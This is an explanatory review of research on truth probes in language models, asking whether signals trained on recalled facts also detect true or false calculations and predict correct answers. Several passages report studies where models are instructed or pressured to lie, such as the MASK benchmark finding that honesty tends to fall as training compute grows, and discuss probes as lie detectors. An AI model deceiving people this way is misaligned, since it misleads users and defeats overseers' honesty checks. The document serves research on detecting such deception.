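# Do truth signals inside language models cover conclusions they compute as well as facts they recall?

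## What is a truth signal, and how does recalling an answer differ from computing one?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one short piece at a time. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A truth signal is a pattern in the activations that tracks, for example, whether a sentence is true or an answer is right. Researchers look for these patterns by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations. Since 2022, they have repeatedly found that probes can separate true sentences from false ones with accuracy well above chance.

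A false answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or had the right answer available and gave another one. If the activations differ between those two cases, a developer could use a probe as an honesty check. But researchers have trained most probes on facts the model had memorised, such as which country a city is in. Much of what people want from models, such as mathematics, programming and planning, requires the model to work out its conclusions. It takes separate evidence to show whether a truth signal exists for those conclusions too, and whether the same probe can read it.

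### How text becomes a vector

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of processing stages called layers. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains that each layer reads the vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. Some components of a layer move information between tokens, and others transform each token's vector separately.

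The main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors, and a researcher has to choose among them. Researchers usually choose the final token, often the full stop, because information in models of this type flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and only the last position has had access to the entire sentence.

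In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which positions in a sentence affect a model's verdict on whether it is true. They gave a model the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced individual vectors with those from a run on the true sentence about Toronto. Replacing vectors at the end of the sentence pushed the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE, which suggests that the model collects information about the whole statement there.

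### How a probe works

Each vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. To train a probe, a researcher feeds the model a few hundred or a few thousand statements with known labels and saves one vector for each. The simplest recipe then takes the average of the true points and subtracts the average of the false points:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

The arrow w is the truth direction. A new statement with vector x gets the score s = w · (x − m), where m is the average of all the training points and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score counts as "true". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

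For a two-dimensional example, suppose the true statements average (4, 2) and the same number of false ones average (1, 3). Then w = (3, −1) and m = (2.5, 2.5). If a new statement is at (3, 2), subtracting m leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the score is 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2. The logistic function turns this into about 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as true with some confidence.

Logistic regression, the other common method, has the same form but finds w differently. It starts with an initial arrow and adjusts it in small steps to bring the outputs as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Poulis and colleagues trained their probes this way, with 1,000 steps on 70% of each dataset, and tested them on the rest.

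The two methods can classify equally well and still find different directions. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to interference. If some other property of the sentences varies along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from that property to separate true sentences from false ones more cleanly, and the direction it finds no longer matches the truth direction.

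They tested each arrow by adding it to the activations of false statements and measuring how the model's labels changed, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with probes trained on cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Such interventions are needed because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

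Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, still prefer the plain difference of means because more finely tuned probes transferred worse when the answer format changed.

### AUROC and transfer

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true item gets a higher score than a random false one. If three true statements score 2, 1 and −0.5, and three false ones score 0, −1 and −2, there are nine true–false pairs. The true statement scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so its scores are systematically related to truth but have the wrong sign.

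AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", so it is convenient for comparing classifiers but can slightly overstate how well they work in practice. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied a classifier to 245 sentences that a model had generated, about half of them true. At one layer the AUROC was 0.76, but the accuracy was only 64% because the classifier called too many sentences true. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 brought the accuracy to 71%. Anyone who deploys a probe has to fix such a cut-off in advance. *Did you lie?* (2026) sets the cut-off for its lie detector so that the detector flags 1% of a standard set of ordinary responses.

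Transfer is how well a probe works, without retraining, on material it was not trained on. Testing it is the main way to catch a probe that has picked up some accident of its training set. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy, which shared wording cannot explain.

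Transfer can also fail badly. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, although the same probes were nearly perfect on the sentences without "not". The probes at those layers had apparently learned something closer to whether the city and country go together than whether the sentence is true. The problem was gone by the middle layers.

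### Four things that go by the same name

Researchers use "truth signal" and related terms for at least four different quantities. These differ in the label the probe learns to predict and in when the researcher reads the activations, though the mathematics can be identical. The sum 37 + 15 can illustrate all of them.

Statement truth is the truth of a sentence that the model reads but someone else wrote. For example, the label for "37 + 15 = 53" is "false" whatever the model would have answered for 37 + 15. Marks and Tegmark study only this sense of truth, and explicitly exclude correct question answering, deception and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly.

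Answer correctness concerns what the model itself has produced. If it writes 53 when asked for the sum, the label is "wrong". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this without a probe. They showed a model its own answer and took the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they call P(True). They also point out that in their set-up the model cannot tell tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. That brings answer correctness close to statement truth, and Jang and colleagues find something similar with probes. When tested on another model's answers, a probe fitted on a model's own answers came within 0.009 AUROC of a probe fitted directly on the other model's answers. Asking whether the answer was correct made a larger difference, raising AUROC from 0.741 at the end of the candidate answer to 0.812 after the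 question.

Expected correctness is assessed before the model answers. When the model has only read "What is 37 + 15?", there is no statement yet that could be true or false, so the label records whether the coming answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues call the estimate P(IK), for "I know", and concede that a classifier trained on it might be learning how hard a question is in general. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) shows that the method for detecting truth needs little change to predict correctness: it trains the same small network once on statements labelled true or false, and once on questions alone, labelled by whether the model's answer turns out to be truthful.

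The remaining quantity is a mismatch between the model's output and what it represents as true. If the model has the right sum available but outputs 53 anyway, the label is "lie". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a workable definition: the model was instructed to deceive, and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe built by the same method as before, using the difference between the averages for deceptive and honest responses.

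A probe trained to detect one of these quantities can easily end up detecting another, so its name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. When a model answers honestly and correctly, its output matches the right answer, so a probe trained only on such cases may have learned to read either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem with a game in which the model sometimes has to deceive. Probes fitted on the model's cooperative moves read the true value at middle layers and gave the reverse at later ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes for truth, lying and deception, and reports that the biggest difference between them is what their training data contained.

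### Recalling and computing

A model retrieves an answer when it recalls what training stored in its weights, and computes one when it derives the answer through intermediate results. Judging "Paris is in France" is an almost pure case of retrieval. To check "37 + 15 = 52" by calculation, a model has to add two numbers and compare the sum with the stated answer. To check "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" the same way, it has to find 52 and 4, keep both, divide, and then compare.

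A word problem also requires the model to work out which operations to use. If a baker sells 37 loaves in the morning and 15 in the afternoon at two dollars each, the model must recognize that it should add the loaves and multiply by the price before it can calculate the total of 104 dollars. Models usually write out the steps of such problems. This chain of thought puts the intermediate results into the text, where the model can use them to generate later tokens.

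The two equations come from the test set of Poulis and colleagues, who grade difficulty by the number of operations a check requires. Their false equations are off by only 1 to 10, so the size of the number doesn't reveal which equations are false. The set also includes statements that require computation but contain no equation. For example, checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires recalling five facts and counting.

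The line between recalling and computing is blurred, partly because a model may have memorised the answer to what looks like a calculation. It has probably seen thousands of instances of 7 × 8 = 56 in training, so it can answer without multiplying. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) notes that simpler problems often rely on associative memory built up through repeated exposure, much as an adult produces 56 without consciously working it out.

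There is also evidence that recall and computation overlap in a model's weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorts components of the weights by curvature, or how sharply changing them affects the model's error. Verbatim memorisation depends on the low-curvature components, and removing them also impaired factual recall and arithmetic. The paper therefore places tasks on a continuum between memorising and reasoning.

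Some questions involve both processes. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this process inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found an internal representation of Texas as an intermediate step to answering "Austin". The model recalls both facts, but it computes the answer by the definition above because the answer depends on an intermediate result.

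A model can sometimes use recall in place of computation. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is phrased as a counting problem, but a model can settle it by checking two facts. Poulis and colleagues recorded activations that suggest it does.

The wording of a question does not determine how a model answers it. A model is unlikely to have stored the results of sums with several operations on arbitrary two-digit numbers, so experiments that use them give much better evidence about computation than experiments that use multiplication tables.

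### Honest errors and deliberate falsehoods

Whether an output is true is separate from whether the model represents it as true. An output is called "believed" here if the model represents it as true. The table shows the combinations for a model that has to add 37 and 15.

| | Believed output | Disbelieved output |
|---|---|---|
| **True output** | Correct and honest: the model arrives at 52 and writes 52. | True by accident: it forgets to carry the 1, arrives at 42, has an instruction to answer wrongly, and writes 52. |
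| **False output** | Honest error: it forgets to carry the 1, arrives at 42 and writes 42. | Deliberate falsehood: it arrives at 52 and writes 42. |

Philosophers have long used accidentally true statements to show that a lie need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied because he stated what he believed to be false and intended his interrogators to believe it. A sincere mistake is not a lie on this definition.

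An accuracy check compares the output with the world, and an honesty check compares it with what the model represents as true. In the example of the forgotten carry, a perfect accuracy check flags the wrong sum, but a perfect honesty check correctly passes it because the model wrote the answer it had arrived at. A developer who relies on the honesty check alone will miss the error. In the example of the accidental truth, the honesty check should flag the output and the accuracy check should pass it.

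Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty in the same models. They first pressured each model to misstate a fact, for instance with a prompt that called for a misleading press statement. They then asked a neutral question about the same fact three times and took the answer as the model's belief only if it was consistent. They counted the reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). A test that rewards correct answers can therefore make a model look more honest just because it has more knowledge.

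Some cases don't fit the table. Ren and colleagues needed a separate category for models with no consistent belief, and a probe may likewise return a score near the middle. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a probe disagreed with the model's own answer, using two models that were small even by 2023 standards. In most of these cases, the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions, which we would expect from a deliberate falsehood, were common on only one of three datasets. A disagreement between a probe and an answer is therefore weak evidence of lying unless both are confident.

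### Where the idea came from

Research on truth directions expanded after Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that people would one day be unable to label the outputs of advanced models, so they designed a method that needs no labels. It completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then looks for a direction that gives the two versions suitable probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. Because one version is true and the other false, these should add up to 1 and should not both be one half. Training minimises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The resulting probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's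 accuracy held steady.

Azaria and Mitchell returned to labelled data in 2023. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, trained a small non-linear network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They suggested that a truth signal may exist because text is more likely to continue with a correction after a false statement, so distinguishing true from false helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues reproduced a version of this in a one-layer toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They trained it on data in which statements appeared alongside others of the same truth value. The model memorised the individual facts before it began to separate true from false along a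 line.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark used cleaner datasets and the difference of means. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they relied mostly on recalled facts. Their number comparisons come closest to arithmetic but involve no intermediate result. Burns and colleagues had earlier tested a wider range of material, with datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, textual inference and story endings. They mention "Is 22+59=237?" as a question their method should be able to handle, but none of their ten datasets contains sums. Poulis and colleagues later tested calculations and found that probes trained on facts performed worse as the number of steps grew.

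## Does a probe trained on facts recognise true and false calculations?

Poulis and colleagues wrote true and false statements for nine tasks to test how far truth directions generalise beyond recalled facts. All six factual tasks depend on knowing which country a city is in, so a probe that works on F0 but fails on F4 is not failing simply because the model lacks the facts.

| Task | What a check requires | Example |
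|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Boston is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
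| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, followed by six cities. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. Poulis and colleagues used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion. They trained a separate probe for each task at every layer, then applied it to the other tasks at the same layer. In the basic version, the model reads only the statement, without a question. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the drop in transfer on the harder factual tasks appeared in all four models.

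### Facts become readable early and sums late

Probes trained and tested on F0 are almost perfect from layer 8 onwards, and those for F1, F2 and F3 reach that level by the middle layers. At layer 12, a probe for one-operation sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65, but it improves sharply in later layers. Probes also succeed late on the two harder counting tasks, which contain no equations and rest on the same city facts as F0. The delay therefore can't be specific to numerals and operators.

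*The Truth Was Never Gone* found a similar delay in its deception game. When the prompt stated the secret value, a probe could read it perfectly by layer 4 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. When a model had to infer the value, the same kind of probe was still at chance at layer 16.

Part of the reason is that the model has to compute a sum before it can compare anything with it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the smallest Gemma model three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. At layer 5, their probes recovered the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they recovered the first digit of the correct total with over 90% accuracy only in the deeper layers.

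The choice of layer can therefore change the conclusion. Researchers often pick the layer where true and false factual statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, which for this Llama model is around layer 12. Anyone who tested sums only at that layer would conclude that the model barely distinguishes correct sums from incorrect ones.

### Why early probes reverse on "not"

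The near-zero AUROC of early fact probes on negated sentences has a fairly simple geometric explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One, called t<sub>G</sub> here, points from false to true in any sentence. The other, t<sub>P</sub>, depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains a negation. It points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. In simplified form, the arrows from false to true are:

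affirmative sentences: t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>

negated sentences: t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences finds the upper arrow. How it scores negated sentences depends on the product of the two:

(t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>) · (t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>) = |t<sub>G</sub>|² − |t<sub>P</sub>|²

If the polarity part is the larger one, the result is negative and the probe ranks negated sentences backwards.

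Poulis and colleagues measured both parts layer by layer. At layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 9%, so the formula predicts a reversal. At layer 12 each explained about 33%. By layer 16 the general direction explained more and the polarity direction was fading. This fits the observed reversal at layers 4 to 10 and the recovery afterwards. Bürger and colleagues had worked at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as a stage the model passes through rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

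How well a probe handles negation also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, at one chosen layer per model. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version. Changing the type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. A weak model may never complete the shift that Poulis and colleagues saw between layers 7 and 16, though neither experiment tests this directly.

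### Transfer between sums and facts

The best support for a shared truth signal comes from the one-operation sums. At layer 25, a probe trained only on equations like 37 + 15 = 52 reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks.

This result is hard to reconcile with the suspicion, discussed in *How well do truth probes generalise*, that a fact probe might separate true from false city sentences by reading a model's representation of "close association", as between Beijing and China, or of "accurate factual recall". An arbitrary two-digit sum offers no such association, so a direction learned from sums that is also accurate on cities is probably tracking something more general.

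The A1 probe may not rely on a full calculation. The false answers are off by 1 to 10, and only an error of 10 leaves the last digit unchanged. For ordinary sums and products, a check of the last digit alone would accept every true equation and about one in ten false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. That check needs only single-digit facts, such as 7 + 5 ending in 2, which the model has almost certainly memorised. Poulis and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut, so A1 is a weaker example of computation than it looks.

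Transfer from sums to facts doesn't guarantee transfer the other way. A direction learned from sums may separate true and false facts because they lie far apart, while the same direction learned from facts may be too imprecise for the much smaller gap between right and wrong equations. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation among F0 activations and 29% for F2, but only about 1% for A1. The A1 probe still performs well on new sums, so the small gap can be detected reliably, but it leaves less room for error in a probe trained on facts.

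### More steps, less transfer

The shared signal doesn't extend to equations with many more operations. The A1 probe did much worse on two-operation equations and worse again on three. Training on harder equations didn't solve the problem, since a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. The A2 probe also transferred only weakly to the factual tasks on which the A1 probe had done so well.

The same decline appears with factual statements that involve no arithmetic. A probe trained on F0 still works on negations and conjunctions in the later layers, and on F3, but it fails on F4 and F5. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, close to guessing, although F4's wording is almost identical and only the list is longer. A probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82.

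Poulis and colleagues then shortened the F4 list to find where performance drops. Probes trained on each version were almost perfect with two cities, and most of the drop came when the list had three. Performance fell very little further with four and five. With two cities, the model can recall two facts instead of counting, but with three, judging "exactly 2" requires finding out how many fit. The drop therefore coincides with the point where this shortcut stops working. Statement length is a less likely cause, because it grows steadily with each city while most of the drop comes at the third. Length remains a possible cause of the decline from A1 to A3, where every added operation also lengthens the equation.

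### Asking the model to judge

These results change somewhat when the prompt asks whether the statement is correct. In a second version of the experiment, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on facts with this wording pointed almost at right angles to those trained without it. But probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another, whether the prompt asked for "True/False" or "Yes/No".

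The instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Averaged over the instructed prompts, the A1 probe's AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, weak before, reached 0.96. The instruction mainly helped probes trained on other tasks separate true from false statements in these simple factual tasks, and did little for transfer to the harder counting tasks. In the two Gemma models, the probes trained on counting, rather than those trained on equations, gained most on simple facts.

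The gain seems to require both a request for a judgement and a place to give it, not just extra words. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" and with the nonsense line "Green table running bright", keeping "Answer:" at the end. Both replacements changed the directions considerably, though less than a request for a judgement did, and neither produced the improvement in transfer. When they kept the question and dropped "Answer:", the directions again resembled those of the bare statement.

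*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports a similar result for dialogue. Probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation significantly improved transfer.

Plausibly, a model doesn't have to evaluate a bare sentence, but after "Answer:" it has to prepare a verdict at the same position the probe reads. The probe may then be detecting that verdict, which would make it more useful for some purposes but would also mean that it repeats the model's mistakes. The results on three-operation equations fit this explanation. Their truth was harder to detect with the question than without it, and a probe trained and tested on them under "Is the following correct?"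 scored only 0.59. If the model's verdicts on such equations are little better than guesses, a probe that detects verdicts can't do much better.

### A missing signal or a missing computation?

A low score can mean that the model represents whether the statement is true, but in a direction the probe doesn't cover. Training the probe on more varied material could help with this. A low score can also mean that the model never worked out whether the statement was true, so there is nothing for the probe to find. In that case, the model would have to be more capable or write out its working.

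Much of the F3 probe's failure on F4 comes from missing information that the model has. A probe trained on F4 itself scores 0.82 at layer 25, so the information is present there, but the F3 probe misses nearly all of it. Poulis and colleagues draw the same conclusion and reject lack of capability as the explanation. Rejecting it goes a bit too far, because 0.82 is well below the near-perfect score on F3, and miscounting by the model could account for the rest of the failure.

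A3 looks more like the latter case, but we can't confirm this from the experiment because Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could solve the equations or judge them correctly, which they list as a limitation. The model has to compute every intermediate result in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

*All for One* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the probed model, on bare one-operation problems. It answered 96% of additions and 90% of subtractions correctly, so the probed model should be able to solve most of A1. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. Its accuracy was 80% and 98% on the first two steps but 42% on the last, even though its earlier answers were already in the text. A3 is easier in that its numbers are below 100 instead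 of up to 100,000, but harder in that the model can't write down the intermediate results.

A model can hold the results of a multi-step calculation without writing them out. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) trained probes on a model with about 80 layers to recover the running totals in chains of additions, and largely succeeded. The totals were linearly readable up to roughly layer 50 and became increasingly non-linear after that, so a linear probe in the late layers could miss a result the model has computed. For single additions, Sun and colleagues found that a linear formula treating the digit as a quantity failed at every layer, while a probe that arranged the ten digits around a circle worked about as well as a small neural network. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the final token and acknowledge that truth may be encoded in some other way.

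A model that can produce the right sum may still fail to notice a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. All four models always gave the correct sum for the equations in these problems when asked for it. But they had great difficulty noticing a wrong sum when the solution repeated it, for example by saying that 5 + 8 = 16 and then that Jane had 16 apples. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got only 12% of such cases right.

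These errors went undetected because components in the middle layers compared the two written numbers with each other, and the numbers matched. The correct sum formed only in higher layers, too late for the comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the activations from layer 22 back in at layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on these cases improved by around 81%. A model can therefore compute the right answer and still not represent an incorrect statement as false.

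Poulis and colleagues' experiment did not check whether each model could solve the equations. Adding that check would not be enough, because a probe could still do poorly on equations a model can solve if the model never compared its result with the stated answer. The models would also have to judge whether the stated answers are correct. If the probe failed on equations that a model both solved and judged correctly, that would be much better evidence that the truth signal for calculations lies in a different direction from the one the probe learned.

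### Do other successes require intermediate results?

Bao and colleagues are more optimistic about fact-trained probes. They trained probes on simple statements about the same six topics and report that the probes generalise to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam questions and trivia, and to questions about a text supplied in the prompt. They also used one to filter a model's own trivia answers, which raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Most of these tests used Llama-3.1-8B at around layer 12.

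Success here meant an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low threshold. A more important problem is that a probe can rank statements joined by "and" correctly even if the model never combines the truth values of their parts. Suppose the final token carries one unit of signal for each true part of a two-part statement. An "and" statement is then true when the total is 2 and false when it is 0 or 1, while an "or" statement is true at 1 or 2 and false at 0. True statements have higher totals in both cases, and AUROC depends only on ranking, so adding up the parts gives a perfect score. Real activations are messier, and Bao and colleagues found that "or" was harder than "and" on three topics.

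"Exactly 2 of the following" can't be handled this way. A total of 2 makes the statement true, while 1 and 3 both make it false, so neither a high nor a low total indicates truth. The model has to work out the count and compare it with the stated number. On this analysis, the two studies don't conflict. They agree where they overlap, since fact probes also transfer to F2, an "and" task, in Poulis and colleagues' experiment.

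Most of the question-answering tests also seem to need little more than recall or looking something up. For the exam questions, Bao and colleagues used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and paired each question with a right and a wrong option. Some of the subjects involve calculation, but a score pooled over all 57 doesn't show whether the probe worked on those questions. In the tests with supplied text, the model had to match an answer to a passage or a summary to a news article. These tests show that the probes work on more than facts stored in the weights. Some of the questions may have required an inference, but none of the tests varied the number of inference steps.

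### Unfamiliar text as a rival explanation

Perhaps longer equations and lists are just more unusual text, and the number of steps doesn't matter. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the form of familiar statements while trying to preserve their content. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged words into the unusual order used by the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text.

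On the original True-False dataset, all the methods tested had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. The scores fell as perplexity rose, across four datasets and most of the ten models. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain it. Scores generally didn't hold up better in larger models, and they fell most sharply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

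Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version of the sentences, so they measured whether true and false remained separable. They did not test whether a probe trained on one version works on another, which matters for negation. Negating the sentences did not hurt the probes' performance, presumably because a retrained probe can adjust when the direction separating true from false changes. Typing errors and odd word order did hurt performance, which suggests that true and false had become less separable.

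This finding could explain some of the results for calculations. The exact equation (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 has probably never appeared in the training data, whereas "Paris is in France" has appeared many times. If unfamiliar wording makes the truth signal less clear for facts, unfamiliar equations may make it less clear for calculations, even when the model calculates correctly.

That explanation fits the counting tasks poorly, though. Most of the loss occurred between lists of two cities and lists of three, and a list of three is hardly more unusual than a list of two. The explanation also doesn't account for the F3 probe scoring 0.57 where F4's own probe scored 0.82, because both read the same activations of the same statements. Truth also remained readable after the nonsense line about the green table, although that line came before the statement and didn't garble it. Even for facts,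 perplexity doesn't explain all of the loss, because translation barely raised it and still damaged the signal badly. For arithmetic, a fair test would compare one-step and three-step equations with matched perplexity and length.

### Where the boundary lies

In the evidence so far, probes fail to transfer when the model has to obtain an intermediate result and then use it, whether that result is a number of cities or the value of an expression in brackets. This doesn't match a simple division between recalling and computing. A probe trained on one-operation sums, which are at least partly computed, classifies recalled facts almost perfectly, while probes trained on simple facts fail on counting cities, even though the counts are built from recalled facts.

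Probes can detect whether a recalled fact is true many layers before they can detect whether a sum is correct. A probe at an early layer would therefore appear to show a sharp boundary between recall and computation, but much of that boundary would disappear at later layers.

The evidence for a boundary between one-step and multi-step calculations is strongest for counting, where a probe trained on the task shows that the model contains the information. In multi-step arithmetic, models of 2 to 9 billion parameters quite possibly did not judge correctly whether the calculation was true. If a fact-trained probe gives a long calculation a middling score, the probe could be failing to detect the model's conclusion, or the model may not have reached one.

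## Does a signal that predicts correct trivia answers also predict correct mathematics?

The probes in the last section judged statements that someone else had written. People more often want to know whether the model's own answer will be right, ideally before it starts working on the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict this for trivia questions. The same probes also predicted success on one-step sums, but they did little better than guessing on word problems.

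### Predicting success from the question alone

The researchers gave a model a question, saved its activations at the last token before the answer, and then let it respond. Their direction is the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and those it got wrong, so the label is whether the model will answer correctly.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge collection. The six models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers chose the layer where the direction worked best on trivia, then applied that direction unchanged to five other sets of questions. Three sets require a recalled fact: the country a city is in, a notable person's year of birth, or the winner of an Olympic event. The fourth contains arithmetic problems such as 927 plus 855 and 531 times 955. The fifth is GSM8K, a standard set of school-level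 math word problems.

They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, in per cent, that it could answer. The other was a predictor trained on trivia to identify which questions each model tended to get right. It used a numerical summary of the question's wording, produced by a separate OpenAI model, instead of the model's activations. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

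| Questions | Direction learned on trivia | Text-based predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| One-step sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

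The text-based predictor was more accurate than the direction on trivia in five of the six models. It lost that advantage on new material, and the direction was more accurate on cities and birth years in every model. The activations therefore seem to contain information about what a particular model knows that isn't in the wording of the question.

On sums, the direction beat the best alternative in five of the six models, by 0.17 to 0.35 AUROC. In the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84 for the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the direction wins by 28 to 39 points, but their own results don't support this.

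### What the direction may be measuring

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer. The activations for these questions lay at the low end of the direction, below those for questions that the model tried and failed to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer during training, which makes this evidence a bit weaker, because the direction may partly reflect the difference between refusals and attempts.

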